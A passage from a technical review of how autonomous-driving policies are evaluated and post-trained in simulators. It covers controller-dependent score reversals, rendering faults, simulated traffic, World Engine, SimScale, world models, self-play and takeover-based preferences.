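Here $\Delta v$ is the change in the car's speed from one replanning step to the next. The old plan's target speeds are $p_1$ after half a second and $p_2$ after a full second, and the new plan's target for the same moment as $p_2$ is $q$. Suppose the old plan's targets are 10 and 9.5 metres per second. The simulator moves the car forward half a second, and the new plan replaces the 9.5 with 12. The old plan would have slowed the car by 0.5, but the revision adds 2.5, so the car speeds up by 2.

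Qwen-Drive did this repeatedly. In an earlier set of playback runs on 287 scenes, 83% of the trained policy's plans were slower in the second half second than in the first. But the revisions raised the speed by an average of 2.2 metres per second, and every revision was upward in 196 scenes, compared with one scene for the imitation policy. At one junction, the trained policy accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road, while the imitation policy stopped and then drove on slowly.

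With tracking, the trained policy's revisions averaged only +0.58 metres per second, probably because the controller and car model can't produce a large jump in speed within half a second, so the next plan starts from a lower speed. Zhu and colleagues did not isolate that effect. ReCogDrive failed differently under playback. Reinforcement learning increased the share of its plans that moved forwards and then backwards from 18% to 36% for the smaller version and from 8% to 35% for the larger one.

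NoRD and TOAD kept their gains with both interfaces. NoRD's human-derived motion segments and TOAD's search penalties could each prevent requests that only a forgiving controller can handle, but nobody has tested this by removing the segments or the penalties.

Playback is the less realistic interface because no real car can jump to a requested speed, so the negative results don't predict how these policies would drive on a road. But NAVSIM's controller is only one possible controller, and the same trained network was better or worse than its predecessor depending on what executed its plans. A gain measured with one controller should therefore be attributed to the combination of policy and controller. Reactive traffic would not have removed the problem. In the earlier playback runs, Qwen-Drive's loss was 0.38 with replayed traffic and 0.36 with reactive traffic.

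### Faults in rendered images

NAVSIM's first version uses only real photographs, so it has no rendering errors. A simulator that lets the car leave the recorded path has to generate new images. Errors in those images don't affect the score of a given trajectory, because the rules use bounding boxes and maps, but they can affect which trajectory the policy plans. A sound policy scores too low if it brakes for a smear that looks like an obstacle, and a policy that has learned the simulator's visual quirks can score too high.

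Cao and colleagues tested their renderings on Latent TransFuser, a camera-only version of TransFuser trained on real photographs. They first replaced the photographs with rendered images from the same positions. The policy's internal map of roads and vehicles overlapped less with the true map (37.6%, down from 46.0%), but the Extended PDM Score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. With images from positions away from the recorded path, the overlap was almost unchanged at 36.9%, but the score dropped to 44.2. Cao and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar positions, rather than faults in the images, cause most of the drop. An average overlap could still hide a rare but serious fault, such as a missing pedestrian.

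Other policies may be more sensitive. Zhu and colleagues made the same replacement for Qwen-Drive, using World Engine's images at recorded positions. The PDM Score fell by 0.079 for the imitation policy and 0.071 for the trained one. The similar losses suggest that poor images alone did not reverse Qwen-Drive's gain, but the test didn't cover the positions the car reached later.

Simulated images are least reliable when vehicles interact. If the tested car overtakes another, its rear camera should show the front of the overtaken car, which the recording may never have captured. Hu and colleagues show a case where a standard reconstruction smears that car's body. In their tests, replacing the whole vehicle with a generated model lowered its similarity to real photographs from 17.1 to 16.0 decibels (peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better). Repairing only the poorly observed parts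 and then correcting the image raised similarity to 18.0.

Most reconstructions also freeze the brake lights and indicators as they were recorded. Hu and colleagues ran their 288 scenes with and without working lights. The path changed by more than 10 centimetres in 24% of scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy from NVIDIA, and in 22% for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A policy that reads brake lights gets no early warning in a simulator where they never come on, so it can drive worse there than on real roads and receive a score that is too low.

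### Unfamiliar images or the wrong objective

Moving a policy from an open-loop test to a closed-loop one changes both its input images and its task. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these changes by running policies trained for NAVSIM in a closed-loop simulator that can load scenes from several datasets.

They define the loss from changed images as

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = J(\pi^{\text{source}}) - J(\pi^{\text{target}})$$

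where $J$ is the total reward in closed loop, $\pi^{\text{source}}$ is the policy with the kind of images it was trained on, and $\pi^{\text{target}}$ is the same policy with the new simulator's images. In one experiment, they kept the car's motion fixed and changed only the images. The plans became much worse, but a small added network that translates the image features from one domain to the other recovered most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues therefore call this part of the gap largely recoverable.

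The other part is a mismatched objective. Let $H$ be the length of a plan and $k$ the portion the car executes before it replans. Open-loop training treats $k$ as if it were equal to $H$, so it values a plan as though the car would follow it to the end. In closed loop, the car may follow only the first half second. The value of that half second depends on the position it leaves the car in, how others respond, and what the policy plans next. Zhao and colleagues define the loss as

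$$\Delta_{\text{obj}} = J_{k^*}(\pi_{\text{CL}}) - J_H(\pi_{\text{OL}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{CL}}$ is a policy optimized for closed-loop driving with the best replanning interval $k^*$, and $\pi_{\text{OL}}$ is one optimized for whole plans.

Zhao and colleagues consider this the main, structural cause of the gap. Their evidence is that the difference between open-loop and closed-loop returns widens once the simulation runs longer than the plan, and that the correlation between the two falls sharply at the same point. The timing fits their explanation, but errors in reading unfamiliar images also have more time to accumulate on a longer drive.

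They also propose a remedy that doesn't retrain the policy. It translates the image features, rescores the policy's candidate plans over the planning horizon only, and keeps the unused part of the previous plan unless a new one scores higher. The table shows results on navhard scenes. The driving score ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the Extended PDM Score and route completion. The other vehicles either follow the Intelligent Driver Model or behave adversarially to create dangerous situations.

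| Policy | Reactive, before → after | Adversarial, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45.3 → 62.7 | 38.7 → 55.0 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.9 → 54.0 | 28.2 → 47.6 |
| RAP | 60.0 → 79.1 | 51.8 → 65.9 |

The gains of 14 to 22 points suggest that the mismatch is less fixed than the word "structural" implies, since the policies' own candidates already included better choices. DiffusionDriveV2, the version trained with rule-score rewards, scores 3 points higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM but 13 points lower in the closed-loop test. As in the reversals with playback, training on the score improved the open-loop result, while the closed-loop result got worse.

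### How well the scores agree with closed-loop driving

Dauner and colleagues, who developed NAVSIM, have substantial evidence in defence of its PDM Score. They tested 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenes in nuPlan and found that the score tracks closed-loop results better than a distance-based score does. Switching the closed-loop traffic from replayed to reactive made little difference to the agreement.

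The agreement that Cao and colleagues found across 83 planners for NAVSIM's second version was a correlation of 0.89 for the two-stage test and 0.83 for single-stage versions. The two-stage correlation stayed above 0.85 when they kept only a quarter of the synthetic starting points, about three per scene.

These figures justify using the short test as a substitute for nuPlan's longer one. They are weaker evidence about real driving, because the two tests share many assumptions. The PDM Score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two scores apply similar rules, and both tests execute plans with the same kind of controller. The planners also received exact positions and maps instead of camera images, so the correlations can't reveal errors caused by rendering. Cao and colleagues state that they have not shown a correlation with driving on real roads.

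The PDM Score predicted closed-loop results less well in the CARLA simulator than it had on nuPlan. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 models on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They think the PDM Score's assumptions about how other road users react are a likely cause of its weaker predictions. No existing open-loop measure they tested had a correlation with closed-loop results above about 0.61. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. But all 82 models are variants of TransFuser, and many differ only in how long they trained or in how many of their connections the researchers switched off at random. Ranking variants of one design may be harder than ranking different designs.

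*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collects published results for 15 methods with different designs. Only eight have complete results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and across those eight, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks' overall scores is 0.90. In a separate set of seven methods, the correlation between distance from the human trajectory and the driving score is −0.36. For a useful error measure, it would be close to −1.

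Eight methods are too few to say much about the individual subscores. The rank correlations are 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for drivable-area compliance, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for collisions. With eight methods, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, and only progress does. The collision subscores also all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so there is little difference to rank. Bench2Drive's driving score doesn't check time to collision, which would partly explain a weak correlation there. Repeated runs of one model on Bench2Drive also differ by about 5 points, more than the difference between some methods ranked next to each other.

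The largest disagreement is over SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It has the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision subscores of the eight. The paper's explanation, that SafeDrive is overcautious and Bench2Drive penalizes it for driving too slowly, is doubtful. Under the Bench2Drive protocol used for the comparison, slow driving counts towards a separate efficiency measure instead of the driving score. SafeDrive's progress subscore (84.3) is also higher than those of VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), both of which beat it in closed loop.

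All of these correlations compare average scores across policies, but training uses the scores of single trajectories. It moves the policy towards the highest-scoring trajectories, including any that score well because of a simulation error. A measure can therefore rank existing policies well and still be a poor training target, as the results for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive under playback suggest.

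### Simulated drivers that react

The most direct remedy for replayed traffic is to simulate the other drivers too. NAVSIM's second version does this with the Intelligent Driver Model, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that its vehicles strictly follow the centre of their lane, so they can brake but can't swerve or move over to make room. The model can also introduce a new error, because its vehicles brake for whatever is in front of them. A reckless cut-in may therefore succeed, and no rule in the PDM Score counts the hard braking it forces on another vehicle.

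Other simulators learn traffic behaviour from recordings. Hu and colleagues compared three of them with real driving on their 288 scenes. Each time a vehicle braked or accelerated, they measured the time to collision at the start and the peak acceleration. The table shows how much the simulated distributions overlap with the recorded ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The values for OmniNWM are less certain because the researchers had to estimate vehicle positions from generated video.

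| Traffic | Overlap, time to collision | Overlap, peak acceleration | Vehicles that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | – | – | 3.5% |
| OmniNWM | 0.75 | 0.15 | 23.1% |
| RealEngine | 0.86 | 0.43 | 12.7% |
| World Engine | 0.95 | 0.58 | 10.4% |
| Hu and colleagues' model | 0.98 | 0.87 | 9.7% |

Existing models match the timing of real drivers' reactions much better than their strength. World Engine's vehicles react about twice as hard as real ones, with a median peak of 4.7 m/s² against 2.3. RealEngine's vehicles brake in 73% of these moments, compared with 46% in the recordings, and cover 27% less distance. Such errors can make scores too high or too low. A cut-in looks safe if the car behind brakes too hard, and a reasonable following distance can look dangerous if the car ahead does.

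Hu and colleagues first train their simulated drivers to imitate recorded ones. They then place them in a closed loop with a driving policy that sees only rendered images, and fine-tune them with reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward is

$$\sum_m \log \frac{q_m(\xi_m)}{p_m(\xi_m)}$$

summed over all the moments when a vehicle reacts. Here $\xi_m$ is a feature of the reaction, such as its peak acceleration, $q_m$ is how often values in that range occur in the recordings, and $p_m$ is how often they occur in the current simulation. If very hard braking is twice as common in the simulation as in the recordings, each further instance earns $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. If it is half as common, each instance earns +0.69. Separate penalties discourage collisions and leaving the road.

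When trained by imitation alone, the simulated drivers braked in 66% of these moments. Fine-tuning reduced this to 50%, close to the 46% in real driving. Their collision rate is still nearly three times the rate in the recordings, where most apparent collisions are probably labelling errors. Hu and colleagues ran the comparison with only one driving policy, Alpamayo 1.5, and leave training a policy in this traffic to future work.

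## How few simulators and scenes there are, and what that costs

The last limit that Shang and colleagues named in DriveDPO is the scarcity of high-fidelity simulators, which restricts the amount and variety of training data. But a rule score needs more than a simulator. To score one plan, NAVSIM needs:

- a recorded scene, including the sensor readings that the policy plans from;
- a labelled box around every nearby road user for the next four seconds;
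- a detailed map of the lanes, intersections and drivable area;
- software that moves the car and applies the rules.

Anyone can copy the simulator software for free, but new scenes are expensive because someone has to map a city, drive a car fitted with sensors through it and label the recording.

### Public and private driving data

NAVSIM's scenes come from nuPlan, which has 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Only about a tenth of those hours include sensor data. The 103,288 training scenes each cover 5.5 seconds (1.5 seconds of history and 4 seconds of future). They total 158 hours, more than all the sensor data in nuPlan, so many must overlap, and the set contains fewer separate traffic situations than scenes. Scoring 8,192 plans in each scene adds examples of what the car could do there but doesn't add any streets or road users.

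Companies have far more driving data. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that Huawei trained on about 80,000 hours of driving from more than 100 cities, over 600 times as much as nuPlan's sensor data. The recordings come from test fleets and customers' cars, and software labels them. Huawei also has its own closed-loop simulator, which feeds rendered sensor data to the same computer that runs the policy in the car. The researchers have released code and data for a smaller version of their system, built on nuPlan.

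Even 80,000 hours of recordings contain few dangerous moments, because most driving is uneventful. World Engine is meant to get more training out of the few that are recorded.

### Practising recorded failures

Zhu and colleagues used World Engine's simulator to test whether gains persist when the execution interface changes. World Engine's developers built the simulator for training, which they do in four stages.

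1. **Find failures.** They train a policy by imitation on half of NAVSIM's training set and let it plan in each of those scenes. A simple non-reactive simulator plays out the plans. In 5,340 scenes, about a tenth of the total, the car hits something or leaves the road.
2. **Rebuild the scenes.** They reconstruct each of these scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, from 3 seconds before the key moment to at least 8 seconds after it. Vehicles are separate from the background, so the simulator can move them.
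3. **Vary the traffic.** A diffusion model generates new movements for the other road users. In one method, it shifts the destination of each nearby vehicle by up to a metre. In another, it sends one of the nearest vehicles to almost the same spot the tested car is heading for, which often produces an aggressive cut-in. The developers discard scenes where vehicles leave the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start.
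4. **Post-train the policy.** The policy drives through the new scenes in closed loop. The developers keep the moments when it fails, nearly fails or strays far from human driving, and use them for reinforcement learning together with ordinary recordings.

The last stage maximizes the total reward over a drive, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The reward follows the PDM Score's formula except for a few details, such as a time-to-collision limit of 1.0 seconds instead of 0.9. World Engine therefore adds new situations but scores them by almost the same rules as NAVSIM.

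The test uses the same 288 difficult scenes from NAVSIM's test set that Zhu and colleagues used, again with four-second drives. Here the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model. A drive succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road. In the table, the first two columns of results are open-loop PDM Scores, and the last three come from closed-loop drives in the rare scenes.

| Training after imitation | Common scenes | Rare scenes | Success | Progress | Closed-loop PDMS |
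|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| More imitation, rare recordings | 87.50 | 52.55 | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Rewards, common recordings | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Rewards, rare recordings | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Rewards, generated replays of rare scenes | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Rewards, own driving in rare scenes | 88.53 | 61.88 | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
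| Full World Engine, with varied traffic | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

The full method cut failures from about 76 of the 288 scenes to 32. Training with rewards on common recordings made the policy fail more often in closed loop, although its open-loop scores rose. Training on rare recordings raised the open-loop score by 12 points but left the success rate almost unchanged. The policy seems to have needed to drive through these scenes during training, since planning from recorded moments didn't help it complete them.

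Part of the increase in success comes from more cautious driving. The generated replays produced a high success rate, but the car covered much less ground. Varying the traffic had the same effect, but milder. Assuming a failed drive counts as no progress, as in NAVSIM, average progress among successful drives was about 63 for the starting policy, 73 after practice with ordinary traffic and 54 after practice with varied traffic. Varied traffic raised the success rate by 11 points but the closed-loop PDM Score, which also counts progress, by only 2.8.

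The policy was also trained and tested in the same simulator, with the same controller and similar rules. Zhu and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning can reverse when the execution interface changes, and the results in the table can't rule out a reversal here.

### How much recorded driving this replaces

To compare World Engine with collecting more data, its developers trained imitation policies on 12,000 to 103,000 scenes. More data steadily improved results in common scenes, but the gains levelled off in rare ones. A policy trained on about 50,000 scenes and then post-trained with World Engine beat the policy trained on all 103,000.

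They then estimated how much ordinary data would produce the same closed-loop gain. The estimate is about 14 times as much in one of the paper's figures, but about 10 times in the text. Both numbers extrapolate the curve far beyond the measurements. Ten times 50,000 is 500,000 scenes, nearly five times the largest set they tried.

Such an estimate is very sensitive to how much each doubling of the data is assumed to help. Suppose each doubling raises the success rate by a fixed number of points. Matching World Engine's gain of 15.2 points would then take about 10 times the data at 4.6 points per doubling, 14 times at 4.0 points, and 34 times at 3.0 points. The measured result, that post-training beat a doubling of the data, is much more certain than any of these multiples.

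### Tests on a production system

Huawei applied the same method to the policy it had trained on 80,000 hours of driving, mixing one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. The next table shows how post-training changed the number of failures in Huawei's own simulator.

| Test scenarios | Cases | Type of failure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
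| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with static objects | −20.0% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Cut-in collisions | −45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Time-to-collision violations | −13.4% |

The project page by Li and colleagues gives 45.5% as the overall reduction in collisions, but that figure applies only to the cut-in tests. The other reductions range from 13 to 24%. They are still notable because the starting policy was already strong and driving in common situations also improved. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often either policy crashed.

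The researchers also tested both policies on about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The safety driver had to intervene once with the original policy, when it failed to respond to a car cutting in, and never with the post-trained one. This is very weak evidence of a difference, because a policy that needs one intervention every 200 kilometres on average still has a 37% chance of completing 200 kilometres without any.

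World Engine rebuilds recorded scenes, so it can't find failures that involve a road layout or kind of behaviour no car in the fleet has met. Its images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and its traffic model is less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. The researchers also acknowledge that their hand-written rewards may miss finer points of what people want from a driver. Repeating the whole process could uncover new failures, but several rounds made their small nuPlan policy unstable.

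### More training scenes from the same recordings

World Engine concentrates on failures, while *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates variations of NAVSIM's training scenes in general. *SIMSCALE* moves the car off its recorded path, by up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres along the road, and renders what the car's cameras would see from there. No human has driven from the new position, so it needs another source for a good trajectory. It either finds a recorded human trajectory that leads back to where the human driver ended up, or lets PDM-Closed plan one using its access to exact positions.

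Trajectories enter the training set only if they pass every check in the Extended PDM Score and have a progress subscore of at least 0.5. Up to five rounds of sampling produced 147,000 scenes with human-like recoveries and 237,000 with PDM-Closed trajectories. The table compares policies trained with and without simulated scenes. The navhard results come from an earlier version of that test, on which PDM-Closed scores 51.3.

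| Policy | EPDMS on navhard | EPDMS on navtest |
|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 24.4 → 30.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 32.6 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, small image network | 38.3 → 46.9 | 82.3 → 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger image network | 41.9 → 48.0 | 84.0 → 84.8 |

The gains on navhard are probably inflated, because the simulated training scenes closely resemble its second stage. Both use starting positions with the same spacing and sideways range, and both render images the same way. The navtest gains of 0.8 to 2.9 points were measured with real photographs from recorded positions, so they are better evidence of a general improvement.

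Results in a third simulator, HUGSIM, are mixed. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding SimScale's data to training raised DrivoR's HD-Score from 35.7 to 38.1, but the average share of the route it completed fell from 49.8% to 46.4%.

The benefit of simulated data depends on the policy. Latent TransFuser, which outputs a single trajectory, stopped improving once it had as many simulated scenes as real ones, and then got worse. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the simulated data containing several good trajectories for similar scenes, which a policy that can output only one blends together. DiffusionDrive can represent several trajectories and kept improving. GTRS-Dense, which scores a fixed set of trajectories, usually did best when it learned only the simulator's scores in the simulated scenes, with no trajectory to copy.

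Simulation quality mattered as well as quantity. GTRS-Dense scored higher with 120,000 scenes of reactive traffic than with 141,000 scenes of replayed traffic, by 0.7 points with the small image network and 1.1 with the larger one. Scenes with sharper reconstructions also worked better than the same number of blurrier ones.

Real scenes are still valuable when simulated ones are available, partly because each new recording can be used to generate more simulated variants. Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 real scenes, generating simulated variants of each set. The relative gain was largest with 10,000 scenes (22.4% for the small network), but stayed high as the real data grew.

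### Whether simulators are still scarce

The shortage of simulators has eased considerably since DriveDPO appeared in September 2025. Researchers can now download World Engine's code and data and SimScale's simulated scenes. Open reconstruction software has also become much faster.

*Instant NuRec* (2026), from NVIDIA, presents a network that turns a 10- to 20-second recording into a three-dimensional scene in about 1.5 seconds. NVIDIA's earlier method, which fits each scene separately, takes about 75 minutes. World Engine's developers made 12,862 reconstructions to cover NAVSIM's training set. Reconstructing that many scenes one at a time would take about 22 months with the earlier method and 5.4 hours with the new one.

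The faster scenes are slightly less accurate, but they seem good enough for comparing policies. NVIDIA's researchers ran five policy configurations through 140 scenes, with six 20-second drives in each, and the five ranked in the same order with both kinds of reconstruction. Matching averages can still hide errors in individual scenes, though, and those errors matter more when each score is a training signal. The network also needs fine-tuning for camera arrangements very different from those in its training data, and it can't reproduce quick movements such as a pedestrian's stride.

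Running a simulator with camera images is still slow. World Engine's platform completed 576 four-second drives in about 25 minutes on eight graphics processors, or roughly three planning steps per second. Rendering took about 15% of each step and the policy's computation took 78%, so faster rendering alone would save little time.

Instant NuRec also leaves the labelling problem largely unsolved. It needs only images from calibrated cameras, and it can separate road from non-road and moving objects from the background. But a rule score also requires the outline of each vehicle, the lanes and their directions, and the route. Public recordings with all of these remain scarce, and both SimScale and the public version of World Engine rely on nuPlan for them. As of late 2026, the shortage that Shang and colleagues described is mainly of labelled, mapped recordings that outside researchers can use.

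### Simulators learned from recordings

A learned world model is a network that predicts what the sensors would show after the car moves. It learns from recordings, so it doesn't need hand-built scenery or a separate reconstruction of each scene. Goff, Hogan and colleagues used one to train policies for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025). Their main model learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours.

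The same network also supplies the correct action, without any rules about collisions or lanes. At each step, it receives the simulated past and a one-second clip of what really happened a few seconds later. It then predicts the next image and a human-like trajectory that leads to that future. If the policy has drifted half a metre to the left, the trajectory brings the car back, and the policy learns to do the same.

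Goff and colleagues tested two policies in MetaDrive, a separate simulator. The policy trained by ordinary imitation returned to a good lane position in 5 of 24 tests and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. The policy trained in the world model succeeded in all 24 lane-position tests and 19 of the 20 lane changes. But the imitation policy's plans were closer to the human trajectories on held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.394. The policy trained in the world model then steered the cars of 500 users, who had it switched on for about 52% of the distance they drove. A conventional system controlled the speed, and the study doesn't report collisions.

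This design is better suited to teaching a policy how to recover than to teaching it what is dangerous. Because the model is given the future in advance, it changes events to reach that future. In one example, it turned a traffic light green to match a later clip. If the policy's plan is reckless, the model may therefore alter the scene to produce the human driver's safe outcome, so the simulation would rarely show a crash that the policy could learn to avoid.

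Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) removes that guarantee of a safe ending. Each simulated road user has its own goal and responds to the tested car, and a second model generates matching camera images and lidar data. The tested system can attempt a complete trip, including routes that no recording covers. The simulated road users are still trained with hand-written rules, losing 10 points for a collision or for crossing a hard boundary, and 2 for getting too close to others. Baidu can draw on a fleet that had driven more than 390 million kilometres by October 2026. Learned simulators reduce the work of building scenes, but organizations with the most recordings have an advantage in training them.

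### Self-play without human driving data

In self-play, every vehicle in a simulated scene runs a copy of the same policy, so the traffic changes as the policy improves. Early copies drive badly and produce the near misses that recordings lack. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to train a camera-based policy without copying any human trajectory.

They first train a teacher that receives exact positions instead of images. Training uses the road layouts in nuPlan's maps, but the simulator sets all starting points and destinations. In 96 hours on 16 GPUs, the simulated vehicles drove more than 2.4 billion kilometres. Each vehicle gets its own mix of reward weights, with a collision weight from 0 to 3, so the traffic includes careful and reckless drivers.

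The researchers then freeze the teacher's planning network and train a new image network to supply its input. They train it on 1.83 million nuPlan frames (about 51 hours of driving), each with an image and the labelled positions of road users. The teacher chooses an action from the labels, and the student learns to choose the same one from the image.

The table shows HD-Scores, which range from 0 to 100, on HUGSIM's scenarios. ECO is a policy trained by imitation and then fine-tuned with trajectory optimization.

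| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 63.4 | 39.1 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 36.0 |
| ECO | 76.4 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 25.5 | 45.2 |
| TerraTransfer | 76.9 | 50.1 | 56.0 | 15.0 | 49.0 |
| Its self-play teacher | 78.0 | 49.7 | 63.9 | 18.5 | 52.0 |

TerraTransfer does best overall among the camera-based policies, but its lead over ECO is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues had to compute two parts of its score differently, because it outputs one action at a time instead of a trajectory. Training on 60% of the frames gave a score of 46.1 and training on 80% gave 44.5, so the score can change by a point or two for no obvious reason. In the extreme scenarios, where other vehicles may deliberately hit the car, TerraTransfer drove so cautiously that it often failed to finish.

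Rowe and colleagues generate images during self-play. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips, which lets it process about 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics processor. The situations the student gets into are labeled by a teacher that knows exact positions, and a final stage adapts the student to real images. On HUGSIM, the resulting policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving and 38.1 for the version with SimScale's data.

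The scores in the two self-play papers aren't comparable, so they can't show which self-play method is stronger. Latent TransFuser has an HD-Score of 36.0 in one paper and 23.7 in the other, while UniAD has 22.4 and 32.7, which reverses the ranking of these two older policies.

Self-play removes the need for human trajectories, but TerraTransfer still needs labelled frames to connect images to positions. It doesn't train on NAVSIM's PDM Score, but it still depends on hand-written rules. Most of its reward terms, such as those for collisions, road boundaries, comfort and lane position, come from GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, and TerraTransfer adds a penalty for changing lanes too often. Its simulator has no brake lights or hand signals and only partial support for traffic lights, so the policy can't learn what these mean from self-play.

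### Preferences without simulator labels

When a person takes control from a driving system, the recording captures both the plan the system was following and what the person did instead, which form a natural preference pair. This pair can be collected without labeling boxes, drawing a map or applying simulator rules. At full scale, *World Engine* uses such events, including disengagements and near-miss alerts, to find difficult situations. It then uses its usual rule-based reward, not the takeovers, to judge which plan is better. Tian and colleagues cite a 2026 project, *Learning from Mistakes*, that uses takeover data directly for post-training.

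Companies with large fleets have an even greater advantage in collecting takeovers than in collecting ordinary recordings. If a policy needs one takeover every 200 kilometres, as Huawei's original policy did in its short road test, collecting 10,000 takeovers would require two million kilometres of driving. A million cars would cover that distance if each drove 2 kilometres, while a single test car driving 100 kilometres a day would need about 55 years.

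A takeover is strong evidence that the driver disliked what the car was doing, but weaker evidence about safety, because the reason for it is often unclear. Drivers may want to change route, park or go faster. Even when they react to danger, the recording doesn't show whether the system would have crashed, and a late, harsh correction isn't necessarily a good example to follow.

Another approach replaces the simulator with a learned reward model, a network that estimates a plan's reward from sensor data. IRL-VLA, a 2025 system, uses one to reward a policy during reinforcement learning. Its reward model learns from the Extended PDM Scores of simulated trajectories, not from human behaviour as is normal in inverse reinforcement learning (the "IRL" in the name), so it reflects NAVSIM's rules and any errors in its simulation. Computing each reward takes less compute, but the method still needs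 labelled scenes. Like the predictors that TOAD searches with, the reward model can also overrate unfamiliar plans, and the policy can learn to exploit those mistakes.

Shang and colleagues suggest extracting preferences from recorded driving without exact labels, which would avoid the simulator's rules altogether. However, it is hard to find the rejected plan for each preference. The simplest method is to reject any plan that differs from what the human did, but this brings back the weakness of imitation. In the street with the parked van, it would reject a plan that leaves more room than the human driver did.

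Recorded near misses are a more promising source of preference pairs. A car's motion sensors register hard braking and sudden swerves, so software could find these events without boxes or maps. It could mark the driving before each event as rejected and a calmer pass through the same place as preferred. However, the two drives would have happened in different traffic, and hard braking is sometimes the right response to someone else's mistake. To tell who caused the event, the software would need to know where the other road users were, which the missing labels would have shown.
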